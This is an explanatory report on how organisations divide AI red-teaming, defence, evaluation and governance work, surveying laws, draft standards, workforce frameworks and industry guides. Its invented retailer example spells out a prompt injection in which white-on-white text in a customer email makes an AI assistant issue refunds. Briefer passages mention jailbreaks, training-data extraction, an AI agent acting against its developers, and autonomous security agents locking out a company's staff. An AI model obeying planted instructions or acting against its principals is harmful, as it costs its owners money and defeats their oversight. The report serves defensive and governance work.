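# AI red teams and blue teams: whether a standard model of roles exists, and what organisations and vendors actually use

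## What red, blue, evaluation and governance teams do

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. A blue team defends the system by building protections, watching for attacks and responding to them. Computer security specialists borrowed the two colours from the military, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have since set up red teams of their own. An AI system also needs people to measure how often it misbehaves (evaluation) and people to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable (governance). Companies divide these four jobs among staff and suppliers in different ways. Without a standard division, outsiders who check the work, such as regulators, learn little from reading that a company "has a red team".

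### Where the colours come from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for much the same work.

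The US Army later taught a broader version of red teaming at Fort Leavenworth, where officers learned to argue against a plan and its assumptions before anyone acted on it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI developers have dropped this practice, testing finished models for flaws but seldom asking whether the project was a good idea.

In Chinese documents, "blue team" may mean the attackers. According to T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army paper, China's armed forces descend from the Red Army, so they call their mock enemy blue. Talbert (2026), in *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs*, reports that Chinese government agencies and major firms also use red for defenders and blue for attackers in cybersecurity, while Chinese security blogs mostly follow the Western convention.

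### An ordinary security exercise

The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a group authorised to imitate a possible adversary's attack on an organisation. Its purpose is to improve security by showing the effects of a successful attack and what works for the defenders. NIST's *blue team* entry has two definitions, so the term was ambiguous before anyone applied it to AI. In one, the blue team defends against the mock attackers over a long period while a neutral "white team" referees. In the other, the blue team is a group of reviewers who examine a customer's network and recommend improvements, often before a red team starts work.

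The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets detailed rules for red-team tests at large banks, insurers and similar firms. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret. The red team, from inside or outside the firm, attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks. The blue team does not know about the test, because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual. When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team. The red team must report within four weeks of the end of the attack. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team must write its own report and the two teams must replay the attack together.

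In purple teaming, red and blue teams work together on the same findings. (A single team that does both jobs is also called a purple team.) The *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) from the European Central Bank (ECB) allows it at two points. It is compulsory after the secret attack, when the teams use it to explore what the attackers could not try. During the attack it is a last resort, for instance when the defenders have detected the attackers so clearly that the test is no longer secret. In one method, called "catch-and-release", the defenders report each detection to the attackers and, if it belongs to the test, unblock the account or machine so that the attack can continue. The ECB does not accept purple teaming as a replacement for the secret phase, because defenders who know the attackers' plan cannot show whether they would have noticed them.

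### Three meanings of "AI red team"

The term "AI red team" most often means people who attack AI systems. They try to make a model, or a product built on one, reveal private data, produce harmful text or take an action it should not take. Scholars and regulators disagree about how much of this counts as red teaming.

The phrase can also mean people who use AI to attack ordinary networks faster or more cheaply, which Majumdar and colleagues list among recent developments in cybersecurity. The attacker may also be an AI agent. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes "autonomous red teams" that look for ways through a company's network and "autonomous blue teams" that detect and block them. In its cautionary example, a blue agent mistakes an end-of-quarter backup for a theft and revokes the administrator's credentials. The red agent reacts with noisier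 attacks, and the two end up locking out the company's own staff.

Only people who attack AI systems are testing AI. In the other two cases, the target is an ordinary network and AI is the tool. A team that uses software to automate its attacks on AI systems is still testing AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team uses its own program, PyRIT, to automate part of its attacks on AI products, while people still direct the work.

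### Why the scheme fits AI badly

In a network exercise, the blue team defends the network against an outside attacker. But an AI model can be the victim and the source of harm at the same time. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that cybersecurity red teams mainly worry about damage to the organisation that owns the system, whereas an AI product can hurt people outside it, for example by harming a user's mental health. This can happen without an attacker, so Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as criminals. An AI agent may also act against its developers' intentions, which makes the software itself the adversary. The nearest parallel in ordinary security is a disloyal employee.

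AI models are also harder to repair. A programmer can often close an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that a model misreads, and have made little progress. Sinha and colleagues concede that ordinary computing also has flaws that can't be fixed, such as Spectre, a weakness in the design of modern processors, and that security staff cope by adding layers of protection. The difference is one of degree, but it means that an AI blue team can often only lower an attacker's odds of success rather than eliminate them.

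It is also unclear who the blue team is for an AI product. At a bank, it is the staff who watch the network, run the helpdesk and handle incidents. With an AI product, the people who can retrain the model work for the developer, the company that trained it. The people who can add guardrails, which are software that filters the model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs, may work for the deployer, the company that put the model into a product or workplace. The staff who would notice an attack overnight may work in the deployer's security department and know little about the model.

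Organisations differ on whether the people who find risks also work on the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and that product teams have the resources to develop the fixes. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to AI red teaming, and found several organisations where the same people or units did both. One safety researcher planned the attacks, ran them, analysed the results and sent suggested improvements to other departments. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a dedicated blue team that works with the red team until the system is retired.

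Sinha and colleagues still want to keep the cybersecurity scheme and extend it. They argue mainly that real attackers take the easiest way in, through either the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them is not imitating an attacker. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component and none of the cyber papers did, while the AI papers left out stages that are routine in cybersecurity, such as preparing for an engagement. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. The review is good evidence that the two communities work separately, but it cannot show that a merged team would find more flaws.

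### Four questions, and a refund

The terms "red team" and "blue team" don't cover two necessary jobs, measuring how often attacks succeed and deciding what the result means for the business. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. One successful attack also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, because a model may respond differently to the same input on another day.

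| Function | Its question | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Can it be broken? | A finding: a weakness that the team has demonstrated and reported |
| Blue team | Can we stop it? | A fix, and a watch for further attacks |
| Evaluation | How often does it fail? | A score from repeatable tests |
| Governance | Is that acceptable? | A decision to accept or refuse the remaining risk |

These are functions and need not be departments. In a small company one person may perform all four.

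This example, with invented figures, is made up to show how the teams' work connects. A retailer's AI assistant reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds. It is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its owner's wishes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a scammer's e-mail causes an e-mail assistant to show its user a malicious link. These attacks work because language models often struggle to tell their owner's instructions from the data they are processing.

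A red team member poses as a customer and e-mails a complaint about a kettle. The e-mail also contains an order to refund the last purchase at once, hidden below the signature in white text on a white background, and the AI assistant issues the refund. The red team member reports the finding and attaches the e-mail so that others can repeat the attack.

One payment might be a fluke, so the evaluation staff write 200 e-mails with planted instructions, each worded differently, and send each one once. The assistant pays in 30 cases (15%), which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 21% for the true rate.

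The blue team builds a guardrail that strips out hidden text and blocks requests that look like orders to the assistant. It also sets an alert for repeated refunds to one account. The evaluation staff run the 200 trials again and 4 succeed, a rate of 2% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 5%.

The decision now passes to governance, the people who set risk policy, accept or refuse the remaining risk, and answer to regulators and the board. A thief can send many e-mails. If each has an independent 2% chance of getting a refund, fifty of them have a 64% chance of getting at least one, or 33% and 92% at the two ends of the interval. The risk committee therefore has the blue team cap automatic refunds at €50. A thousand hostile e-mails would then cost the retailer about €1,000, or €2,500 if the true rate is 5%. The committee accepts that loss in writing and sets a date for the next test.

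Work can still fall between the teams when everyone has done their job. The 200 e-mails were written before the guardrail, so 2% is the success rate of old attacks, and nobody will learn the rate for new ones unless someone sends the red team back to attack the guardrail itself. Nobody has counted the honest customers whose refunds the guardrail now blocks, since that is not an attack and seems to be neither the red team's job nor the blue team's. Nobody is responsible for the four e-mails that still work, either. If the retailer rents its model, the developer may replace it next month without knowing that refunds depend on it, and the test results will then apply to a model that is no longer in use.

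The gap is wider between companies. Sinha and colleagues write that researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models with the same one.

### Five marks of a standard model

The rules of the European test of financial firms close several of these gaps and provide an example of a settled division of work. This division has five distinguishing features, each of which suggests a question to ask about AI.

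| Mark | Question to ask about AI teams | What the European Commission fixed for financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition | Do organisations mean the same thing by the same term? | One legal definition each for red team, blue team, control team and purple teaming |
| A shared role list | Do they name the same jobs, with the same duties? | An external red team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each |
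| A shared place in the organisation | Do the teams stand in the same relation to each other and to management? | The control team should have access to the management board; the blue team does not know of the test |
| A shared way of handing findings to defenders | Does a finding reach the people who can fix it by a known route? | Two reports, a joint replay, and a remediation plan that names who is responsible for each finding |
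| A credential or audit that outsiders recognise | Can a stranger check that competent people did the work? | Testers show certifications and references; the public authority issues an attestation |

The handover rule would have dealt with the retailer's four leftover e-mails, because the firm would have had to name the staff responsible for them, give a root cause and state the risk of not acting on them. The signs of a standard role can appear at different times. A training company can sell a certificate in AI red teaming before employers agree on what the holder should do, and two developers can use the same definition of red teaming while one has its red team write the fixes and the other forbids it.

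## How laws, standards and scholars define AI red teaming

Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers roughly agree that in AI red teaming, people deliberately probe an AI system to find out how it fails. They disagree about who should do the probing, whether the target is a model or the whole product around it, which failures count, and whether the work includes repairs. No published international standard on red teaming settles these questions yet, and in 2025 two groups of researchers argued for different changes to the definition.

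### Laws and official guidance

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. Under this definition, dedicated red teams usually do the work, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, other limitations, and risks from misuse.

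The order's definition covers almost any failure of an AI system, with or without an attacker, but includes only finding the flaw. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, called red teaming at this level of description "strikingly vague". They could not tell from the order which risks red teaming should catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, or how to report and manage the results.

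President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the working definition that Majumdar and colleagues gave that July has the same elements as the order's. Both describe structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's help.

Biden's order had also told the Secretary of Commerce to develop guidelines for red-team tests. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, published AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, in July 2024. Its definition of red teaming is close to the order's but adds stress-testing the system's safeguards. NIST is more specific than the order about who can be on a red team, which may consist of members of the public, experts, a mix of both, or people working with an AI system. It ties the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise, and advises organisations to analyse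 the results further before basing governance decisions on them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires adversarial testing but does not define it, whereas the Americans had defined red teaming. Under Article 55, companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) must conduct and document this testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Red teaming appears in an annex only as an example of adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail. The duty falls on the company as a whole, which may divide the testing and mitigation among its staff however it likes. Unlike the European Commission's rules for banks, the Act does not give red and blue teams separate duties.

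In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Spring and Bawa argue that red teaming has to fit into the testing and evaluation that any software needs. CSET had warned regulators in 2023 that if lawmakers require red teaming when they mean testing in general, and never agree on a definition, companies can interpret the requirement more or less as they please.

CSET was reacting to a competition that the White House co-hosted in August 2023 at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and making it reveal a fake credit card number. Participants typed prompts, which CSET thought was closer to stress-testing software than to what security staff mean by red teaming. Prompting can't test AI systems that take no written instructions.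 It also favours safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending the system against malicious actors), so a team that only writes prompts may never check whether someone could steal the model or tamper with its training data. CSET wanted a shared definition that covers both safety and security.

### Standards in draft

ISO/IEC, the joint name under which the two main international standards organisations publish on information technology, registered a project on red teaming on 15 April 2025. The planned document, TS 42119-7, is a technical specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard. In August 2026 the catalogue of DIN, the German standards institute, still listed the project as an approved work item, which means the working group was at an early stage. ISO/IEC (2025) had already released Part 2 of the same series, a general overview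 of AI testing, in November 2025.

The planned scope of Part 7 is guidance for red teaming any type of AI system. It covers definitions, risks and ways of attack, methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, procedures for reporting findings, and advice on fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. It does not cover team structure, defence, or who should receive the findings. The scope is only a summary, though, and the working group may yet add roles to the text.

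ISO/IEC's subcommittee on AI shares the project with the subcommittee on software engineering, not the one on information security. The methods will follow ISO/IEC's existing standards for software testing where appropriate. Red teaming would therefore enter the international standards as a kind of software test, much as Spring and Bawa see it.

Part 8 of the series covers assessing the quality of generative AI systems that take text and return text, and red teaming is one of its methods. In the proposal, ISO/IEC limits red teaming to safety testing with prompts, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly do it that way today. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's behaviour. This definition is almost exactly the narrow one that CSET criticised. The proposal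 also lists Part 7 among the "existing standards" it builds on, although Part 7 is unfinished.

ISO/IEC lists Part 8 as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. Indiplomacy (2026), a news site, reported in April that Singapore had introduced it as "a new international standard".

The proposal for Part 8 also separates red teaming from benchmarking. In benchmarking, testers score a system against a target or criterion fixed beforehand, while red-teamers rely on ingenuity to find weaknesses. Automated attacks make the two hard to separate. A company that sends the same 5,000 hostile prompts to every new model and reports the share that succeed may well call this red teaming, but under the ISO/IEC proposal it looks more like benchmarking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on when such success rates are meaningful, includes a complaint about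 "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". Feffer and colleagues had quoted the same sentence two years earlier, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up.

The European draft is further along. *prEN 18282*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is a cybersecurity standard for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. DIN (2026) gave the public until 15 July to comment on it, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI, not ordinary network security. It concerns attacks by malicious outsiders, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to an honest user.

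The CEN-CENELEC draft gives defence far more space than the ISO/IEC scopes do. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve each type of attack, and to limit its consequences. These are a blue team's tasks, but the draft defines only legal parties, such as the provider, the deployer and the distributor, and a provider could give all five tasks to one engineer. The draft has separate clauses for adversarial testing and "composite and red-team testing", whereas the AI Act, which the standard supports, treats red teaming as an example of adversarial testing.

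| Text | Who tests | What they test | For which failures | Is defence included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Usually dedicated red teams, often with the developer | An AI system | Harmful output, unwanted behaviour, limitations, misuse | No |
| NIST AI 600-1, 2024 | The public, experts, a mixture, or people with AI | A generative model or system | Adverse behaviour or outcomes | Only as something to test |
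| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The provider is responsible | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Systemic risks | Yes, the provider must mitigate |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, in draft | Absent from the scope | Any AI system | Chosen for each assessment | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, in draft | People or models | Text-to-text generative systems | Safety failures that prompts can trigger | No |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282, in draft | The provider is responsible | High-risk AI systems | Outsiders' attacks on AI-specific weaknesses | Yes, measure by measure |

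None of these definitions and scopes includes the term "blue team", so an organisation that took "red team" from them would need another source for its counterpart.

Tests based on ISO/IEC's Part 8 and on the European draft would overlap mainly on prompt injection. Data poisoning is a main subject of the European draft but is outside Part 8's scope. Part 8 also covers toxic or biased answers to ordinary users, which the European draft does not.

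### What people did under the name

A January 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues covers early red-teaming practice as well as definitions. They collected public reports and news stories on six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON competition. They also sorted 104 research papers and analysed the comments that NIST had invited on the executive order. Practice differed in its purpose, the version of the system tested, the testers, their resources and methods, and the decisions that followed.

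Some exercises targeted specific risks, such as those to national security, but more often the aim was to find "harmful" behaviour in general. Developers used handpicked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or other language models as testers. In two cases testing lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People with little time kept returning to risks where a harmful answer was easy to get, so the harder areas may have gone untested.

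Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The organisers published examples of their findings in only half the cases, and outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues see a problem that a better definition won't solve, which is that an internal red team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while an external team may recommend it but usually lacks the power to enforce it. The paper's list of questions for future exercises includes who is in charge of implementing the mitigation.

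Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks on which reasonable people disagree, such as what counts as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that nobody accepts, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues thought this was a poor use of effort. They concluded that there was no agreement on the scope, structure or success criteria of red teaming, and that presenting it as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". Part of the variety comes from their search terms, though. They searched for "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) as well as "red-teaming", so their sample may include work that never uses the second term. The six case studies don't have this weakness, but they depend on what companies chose to disclose.

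Almost three years later, who belongs on the team still varies. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) classifies studies in which people did the red teaming by hand. Nine used subject specialists, four used expert red-teamers, and two used crowdworkers, with one study in both expert groups. The number of participants ranges from under 100 to over 1,000. In most of the studies the participants wrote the attacks, but in a few their role was evaluation, so "red-teamer" in this literature can mean an attacker or a judge.

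### The argument of 2025

Sinha, Feffer and other researchers from the 2024 survey later proposed a remedy. They hold that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its rules, because an AI product is a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and the software share is growing. They add that security specialists already have much of what AI red teams lack. Security specialists agree rules of engagement with the client beforehand, covering the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the legal limits. They use an established procedure, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, to warn everyone affected by a flaw. They also share tools, whereas much AI red-teaming software is research code that nobody maintains. Sinha and colleagues argue that extending these institutions would cost less than building new ones, and that security teams have already adapted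 to the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

The proposal divides duties between the client and the red team. The client sets the goals, protects good-faith testers from legal action and lets them publish after a grace period. The red team keeps to the agreed limits, demonstrates the weakness and makes a fair case for how serious it is. They then work on the fix together. This is the clearest handover in the academic literature on AI red teaming discussed here, and it comes almost unchanged from cybersecurity.

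Opponents think AI is fundamentally different from software, and want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounties for finding them. Sinha and colleagues repeat their point that attackers take the easiest way in, whichever part of the product that is. They add that safe parts can be unsafe in combination, and that careful controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts, so someone has to test the whole system.

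The reply is convincing about attackers but weaker about harms that don't need an attacker, such as damage to a user's mental health. For such harms, Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists. That is sensible, but it means a security team with some AI training could not do the whole job.

Majumdar and colleagues think current AI red teaming is too narrow and want to return to the Army's version, in which a group challenges a plan before anyone acts on it. An AI red team would ask what the organisation has done, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real conditions. Because many failures go back to decisions people made before anyone wrote code, testing the model is only the smaller, "micro" level of the work. At the "macro" level, the red team follows the system through seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception it asks whether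 the problem needs AI at all. During the data stage it asks which people the training data underrepresents. At retirement it looks for private data left in old backups, and for users who still expect the new system to behave like the old one. Besides engineers to test the model, the team needs policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field where the system will operate.

Like Sinha and colleagues, Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, including its catalogues of attackers' methods, standard reports and legal protection for testers. They acknowledge that these practices may not transfer, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people around them. The two groups disagree mainly over whether red teaming requires an adversary. Sinha and colleagues treat imitating one as the defining feature of red teaming, and they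 urge teams to pick a specific attacker and stick to it. By that test, a meeting about whether to build a product would be risk management, because it has no attacker to imitate. Majumdar and colleagues would answer that a red team brought in after the product exists is too late to question its purpose.

If Sinha and colleagues are right, an organisation can put its red team in the security department, have it report findings in the usual way, and leave governance to decide what risk is acceptable. If Majumdar and colleagues are right, the red team takes on part of governance's job, and lawyers and managers can be members. Both papers argue for a position, and neither includes a trial comparing how much the two kinds of team find.

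Both lines of argument continued into 2026. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) takes the wider view. It argues that red teaming still carries the assumptions of its adversarial origins, so practice covers only the risks that are easy to measure, that match regulation or that have caused a public controversy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is closer to the security view. It calls for red-teaming specifications matched to the strength of the attacker, from persistent criminal or other non-state groups up to well-funded states. The specifications would cover who should be on the team and recommend deadlines for repairs. As of July 2026, they were still only proposals.

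CSET wrote in October 2025 that standards are scarce partly because the method is flexible, and designers and testers have to make many choices for each exercise. A common definition would leave most of those choices open. Some of the early work in the survey by Feffer and colleagues was called red teaming, although the testers were mainly exploring what the model could do. That work might well have met the executive order's definition, which covers almost any structured search for limitations. Comparing texts like these can establish whether people agree on the words, but it takes evidence from inside the organisations to find out who does the work and whether anyone acts on the results.

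## Role lists in workforce frameworks and industry guides

Definitions of AI red teaming mostly don't specify who does which job, but several organisations have tried to do so in lists of roles. Governments publish workforce frameworks, which catalogue jobs and skills to help employers write job descriptions and colleges plan courses. Security bodies publish guides to running an AI red team, which usually recommend who should be on it. Auditors and regulators have schemes for assigning responsibility for risk. Most of these documents are voluntary, so they are better evidence of what specialists recommend than of how companies staff their teams.

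### The NICE framework

The main American catalogue is the NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, which NIST maintains. Its building blocks are short statements of tasks, knowledge and skills. A work role combines tasks with the knowledge and skills needed to perform them. A competency area has knowledge and skills but no tasks, and describes what a learner can do regardless of their job, so a company still has to decide which of two people with the same competency attacks the system and which repairs it.

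NIST treats AI security as a competency area. In its *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (December 2025), the area has 70 knowledge statements, 20 skill statements and a new description, which covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the most benefit with the least risk. The previous description, which CISA reproduces on its careers website, was about securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it, and countering the threat when the AI or its users have malicious intent. The older description covers much of the work of an AI red or blue team, but the new one would fit any careful user of AI.

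Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, explains in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* that the competency area will cover the basics, and that NIST also plans to add AI-related tasks to existing work roles or create new roles. Some of those tasks would involve protecting AI from attack, and others would involve using AI for security work.

This has not yet produced an AI work role. NIST's *Your Input Matters* (2026), a January call for comments, proposed three new work roles for supplier risk, general risk management (the closest of the three to a governance function), and running training programmes. Only the supplier role appears in NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released on 28 April. An American company that follows NICE can therefore train its network defenders in AI security, but it has to write an AI red-teamer's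 duties itself.

### The US defence department

The US defence department, which now also uses the name Department of War, has a framework that grew out of NICE. It has 74 work roles in seven groups, according to the *Cyber Workforce Framework* page from the department's chief information officer (DoW CIO). Unlike NICE, it includes AI jobs, and Isnor's *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* slides (March 2026) show where the department puts each one.

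All four functions appear in the list, in three different groups. The Red Team Specialist, a recent addition, is in the "cyber effects" group with the staff who carry out cyber operations. The department's principal cyber adviser leads that group. The cybersecurity group, under the chief information officer, includes defenders such as the Cyber Defense Analyst and the Cyber Defense Incident Responder, as well as the Authorizing Official, who decides whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Test & Evaluation Specialist and the AI Risk & Ethics Specialist are in the data and AI group, which the Chief Digital and AI Office leads.

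The tester is responsible for attacking AI systems. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* describes someone who tests AI tools against adversarial attacks in realistic conditions, chooses the measures of risk, runs statistical tests and checks how users interact with the system. This covers much of what other organisations call AI red teaming. A Red Team Specialist might also attack AI systems, since nothing in the title limits the target, and the department would then have two groups of attackers reporting to different managers.

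The tester must report deficiencies and possible solutions to "appropriate personnel", whom the entry does not identify, and communicate concerns to leadership. DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* describes a second specialist who reviews the security of AI designs, looks for gaps and develops a plan to address them. The same task is on the tester's list of additional duties. Two people may therefore plan the response to the same finding, and the tester's job description does not specify who carries it out.

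The department does more than the other publishers here to verify that staff are qualified for the roles it lists. Staff must first show basic knowledge through a degree, a training course or an industry certificate, and later show on the job that they can do the work. Isnor gives February 2027 as the deadline for the basic qualification in the cyber effects group, and February 2028 for data and AI. If the department keeps to those dates, the title "AI Test & Evaluation Specialist" will have an entry requirement, although only for one employer.

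### Europe's two lists

The European Union has one list for cybersecurity and another for AI. The *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)*, published in 2022 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has 12 profiles, including Penetration Tester (someone who breaks into systems with permission), Cyber Incident Responder, Cybersecurity Risk Manager and Cybersecurity Auditor. None of the titles mentions AI. According to ISC2 (2025), a professional association that certifies security staff, 16 member states had adopted the framework by October 2025 as a national standard, a guide to training or a way of classifying jobs.

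ENISA is revising the framework and plans a public consultation for the end of 2026. Its published aims for the revision include new EU rules, emerging threats and proficiency levels, but do not name AI roles. ENISA says the framework already adapts "seamlessly" to AI.

The AI list is a workshop agreement from the standards body CEN, a type of document that volunteers from companies, universities and elsewhere can write faster than a standard. StandICT.eu's *CEN Workshop Agreement AI Professional Role Profiles and AI Educational Profiles* includes a warning not to treat the agreement as an official European standard. CEN published the final version, CWA 18398, in September 2026. In the announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* (2026), the organisers present it as a reference point for a profession that is still developing, not a complete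 classification.

CEN-CENELEC's March draft, *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles* (2026), sorts AI jobs into seven families, from data processing to governance. It gives the number of profiles as 30 in one paragraph and 37 in the next. Each profile lists the documents and results that the person is accountable for, is responsible for or contributes to. A data scientist, for instance, is accountable for carrying out evaluation tasks but only contributes to the test plan, the results report and the incident response plan. Of all the workforce lists, this comes closest to a division of labour, because it shows several people working on one product with different degrees of responsibility.

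The drafters considered engineers, data scientists and project managers to be in steady demand, and thought the AI Act was increasing demand for compliance officers, risk managers and auditors. They described roles in AI safety, evaluation and monitoring as "emerging rather than fully established", with uneven demand. The March draft suggests that Europe's standards-writers regarded governance jobs as more settled than testing jobs. They also noted that in a small organisation one person often fills several roles without an AI job title, so an organisation with no AI red-teamer on its staff list may still have someone doing that work.

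According to *Twelve Jobs in Search of a Market* (Margiovanni, 2026), Italy's national standard UNI 11621-8 came out on 30 April 2026 with twelve AI profiles. Margiovanni thinks the standard deserves some mistrust because the field changes every six months.

### Japan's guide

Workforce frameworks describe jobs one at a time, while the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) describes a single exercise in 15 steps, with people assigned to most of them. The institute, a government body, wrote it for companies that develop or provide AI systems built on language models.

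The red team has two kinds of member, the attack planner or conductor and the AI system expert. The attack planner analyses the risks, designs and carries out the attacks, and reports the results. This person must know both attack methods and defences, and be independent of the manager whose system is under attack. The AI system expert may be a data scientist or a specialist in the field where the system will operate. For a medical system, the institute suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. A company without a qualified attack planner can hire one from outside.

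Most of the other duties fall to the "development and provision manager", the person in charge of building and running the system. This manager gives the red team information about the system and, where necessary, a test environment. Senior management, the company's risk managers and the people who run connected systems also take part.

The attack planner first drafts a report on which attacks worked, why they counted as successes, whether the system's operators noticed, and what might fix the weaknesses. If a weakness is serious and urgent, the red team tells the people concerned without waiting for the report. The manager then writes the final report, which adds the likely harm to the business, and draws up an improvement plan after consulting the security, IT and risk departments. The plan should set priorities and can combine emergency, provisional and permanent measures. The red team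 disbands once senior management has approved the plan.

This is the most complete process from attack to repair in any of the guides, and it makes one named manager responsible for the repair. But the same manager also finds the budget for the exercise and writes the final report, so an unwelcome finding could be much weaker there than in the attack planner's earlier report. The planner's independence and that earlier report give some protection. Senior management must approve the improvement plan, but the manager presents the final report to them only "if necessary".

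The red team also disbands before anyone makes any repairs. The institute advises management to review progress and check the repairs afterwards, with another round of red teaming if necessary. A company would have to assemble a team again for that.

### OWASP's Guide and Manual

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, takes a permanent red team as its model. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) has a chapter on "mature" AI red teaming, which it says cannot "operate in isolation". At a minimum, the team should work with the staff responsible for model risk, enterprise risk, information security and incident response. Because AI can also cause ethical and legal harm, OWASP adds ethics and governance staff, lawyers, safety researchers, the model's developers and the business departments that use it.

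OWASP recommends that companies formalise these relationships by holding regular meetings, agreeing how to share findings, and setting a process for taking urgent ones to senior management. It also recommends that a group from several disciplines review the measures and thresholds that the red team uses. Each finding gets a severity level, from "low" to "critical", along with the evidence, an assessment of its impact and a recommended fix. OWASP suggests that escalating findings promptly may be the most important test of a mature team.

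The team should combine skills in adversarial machine learning, ordinary security testing, social science, ethics and technical writing. OWASP also accepts that separate groups may handle different harms, with some experts covering bias and toxic output and others covering technical attacks. Red-teamers should also measure how often attacks succeed, trying each one many times and deciding in advance what success rate counts as a weakness. In the retailer's case, the red team would handle the 200 trial e-mails, and there might be no separate evaluation staff.

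The chapter does not name an owner for the repair. Elsewhere in the Guide, OWASP recommends a RACI matrix for incidents, which is a chart of who does each task (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), whose advice they need (consulted) and who has to know (informed). A company could easily extend this chart to red-team findings, though OWASP does not suggest it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses RACI more widely in its guidance on AI responsibilities, with a chart for each security duty. It also worked with OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* project on a guide to red-teaming AI agents.

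OWASP's Guide briefly describes five unnamed "influential" AI organisations, and it does not offer any one of them as the model to copy either. One relies on an automated attack framework, another has its AI red team work alongside its ordinary security teams, and a third recruits a network of outside experts. The fifth does testing and also builds tools that detect and block risky behaviour.

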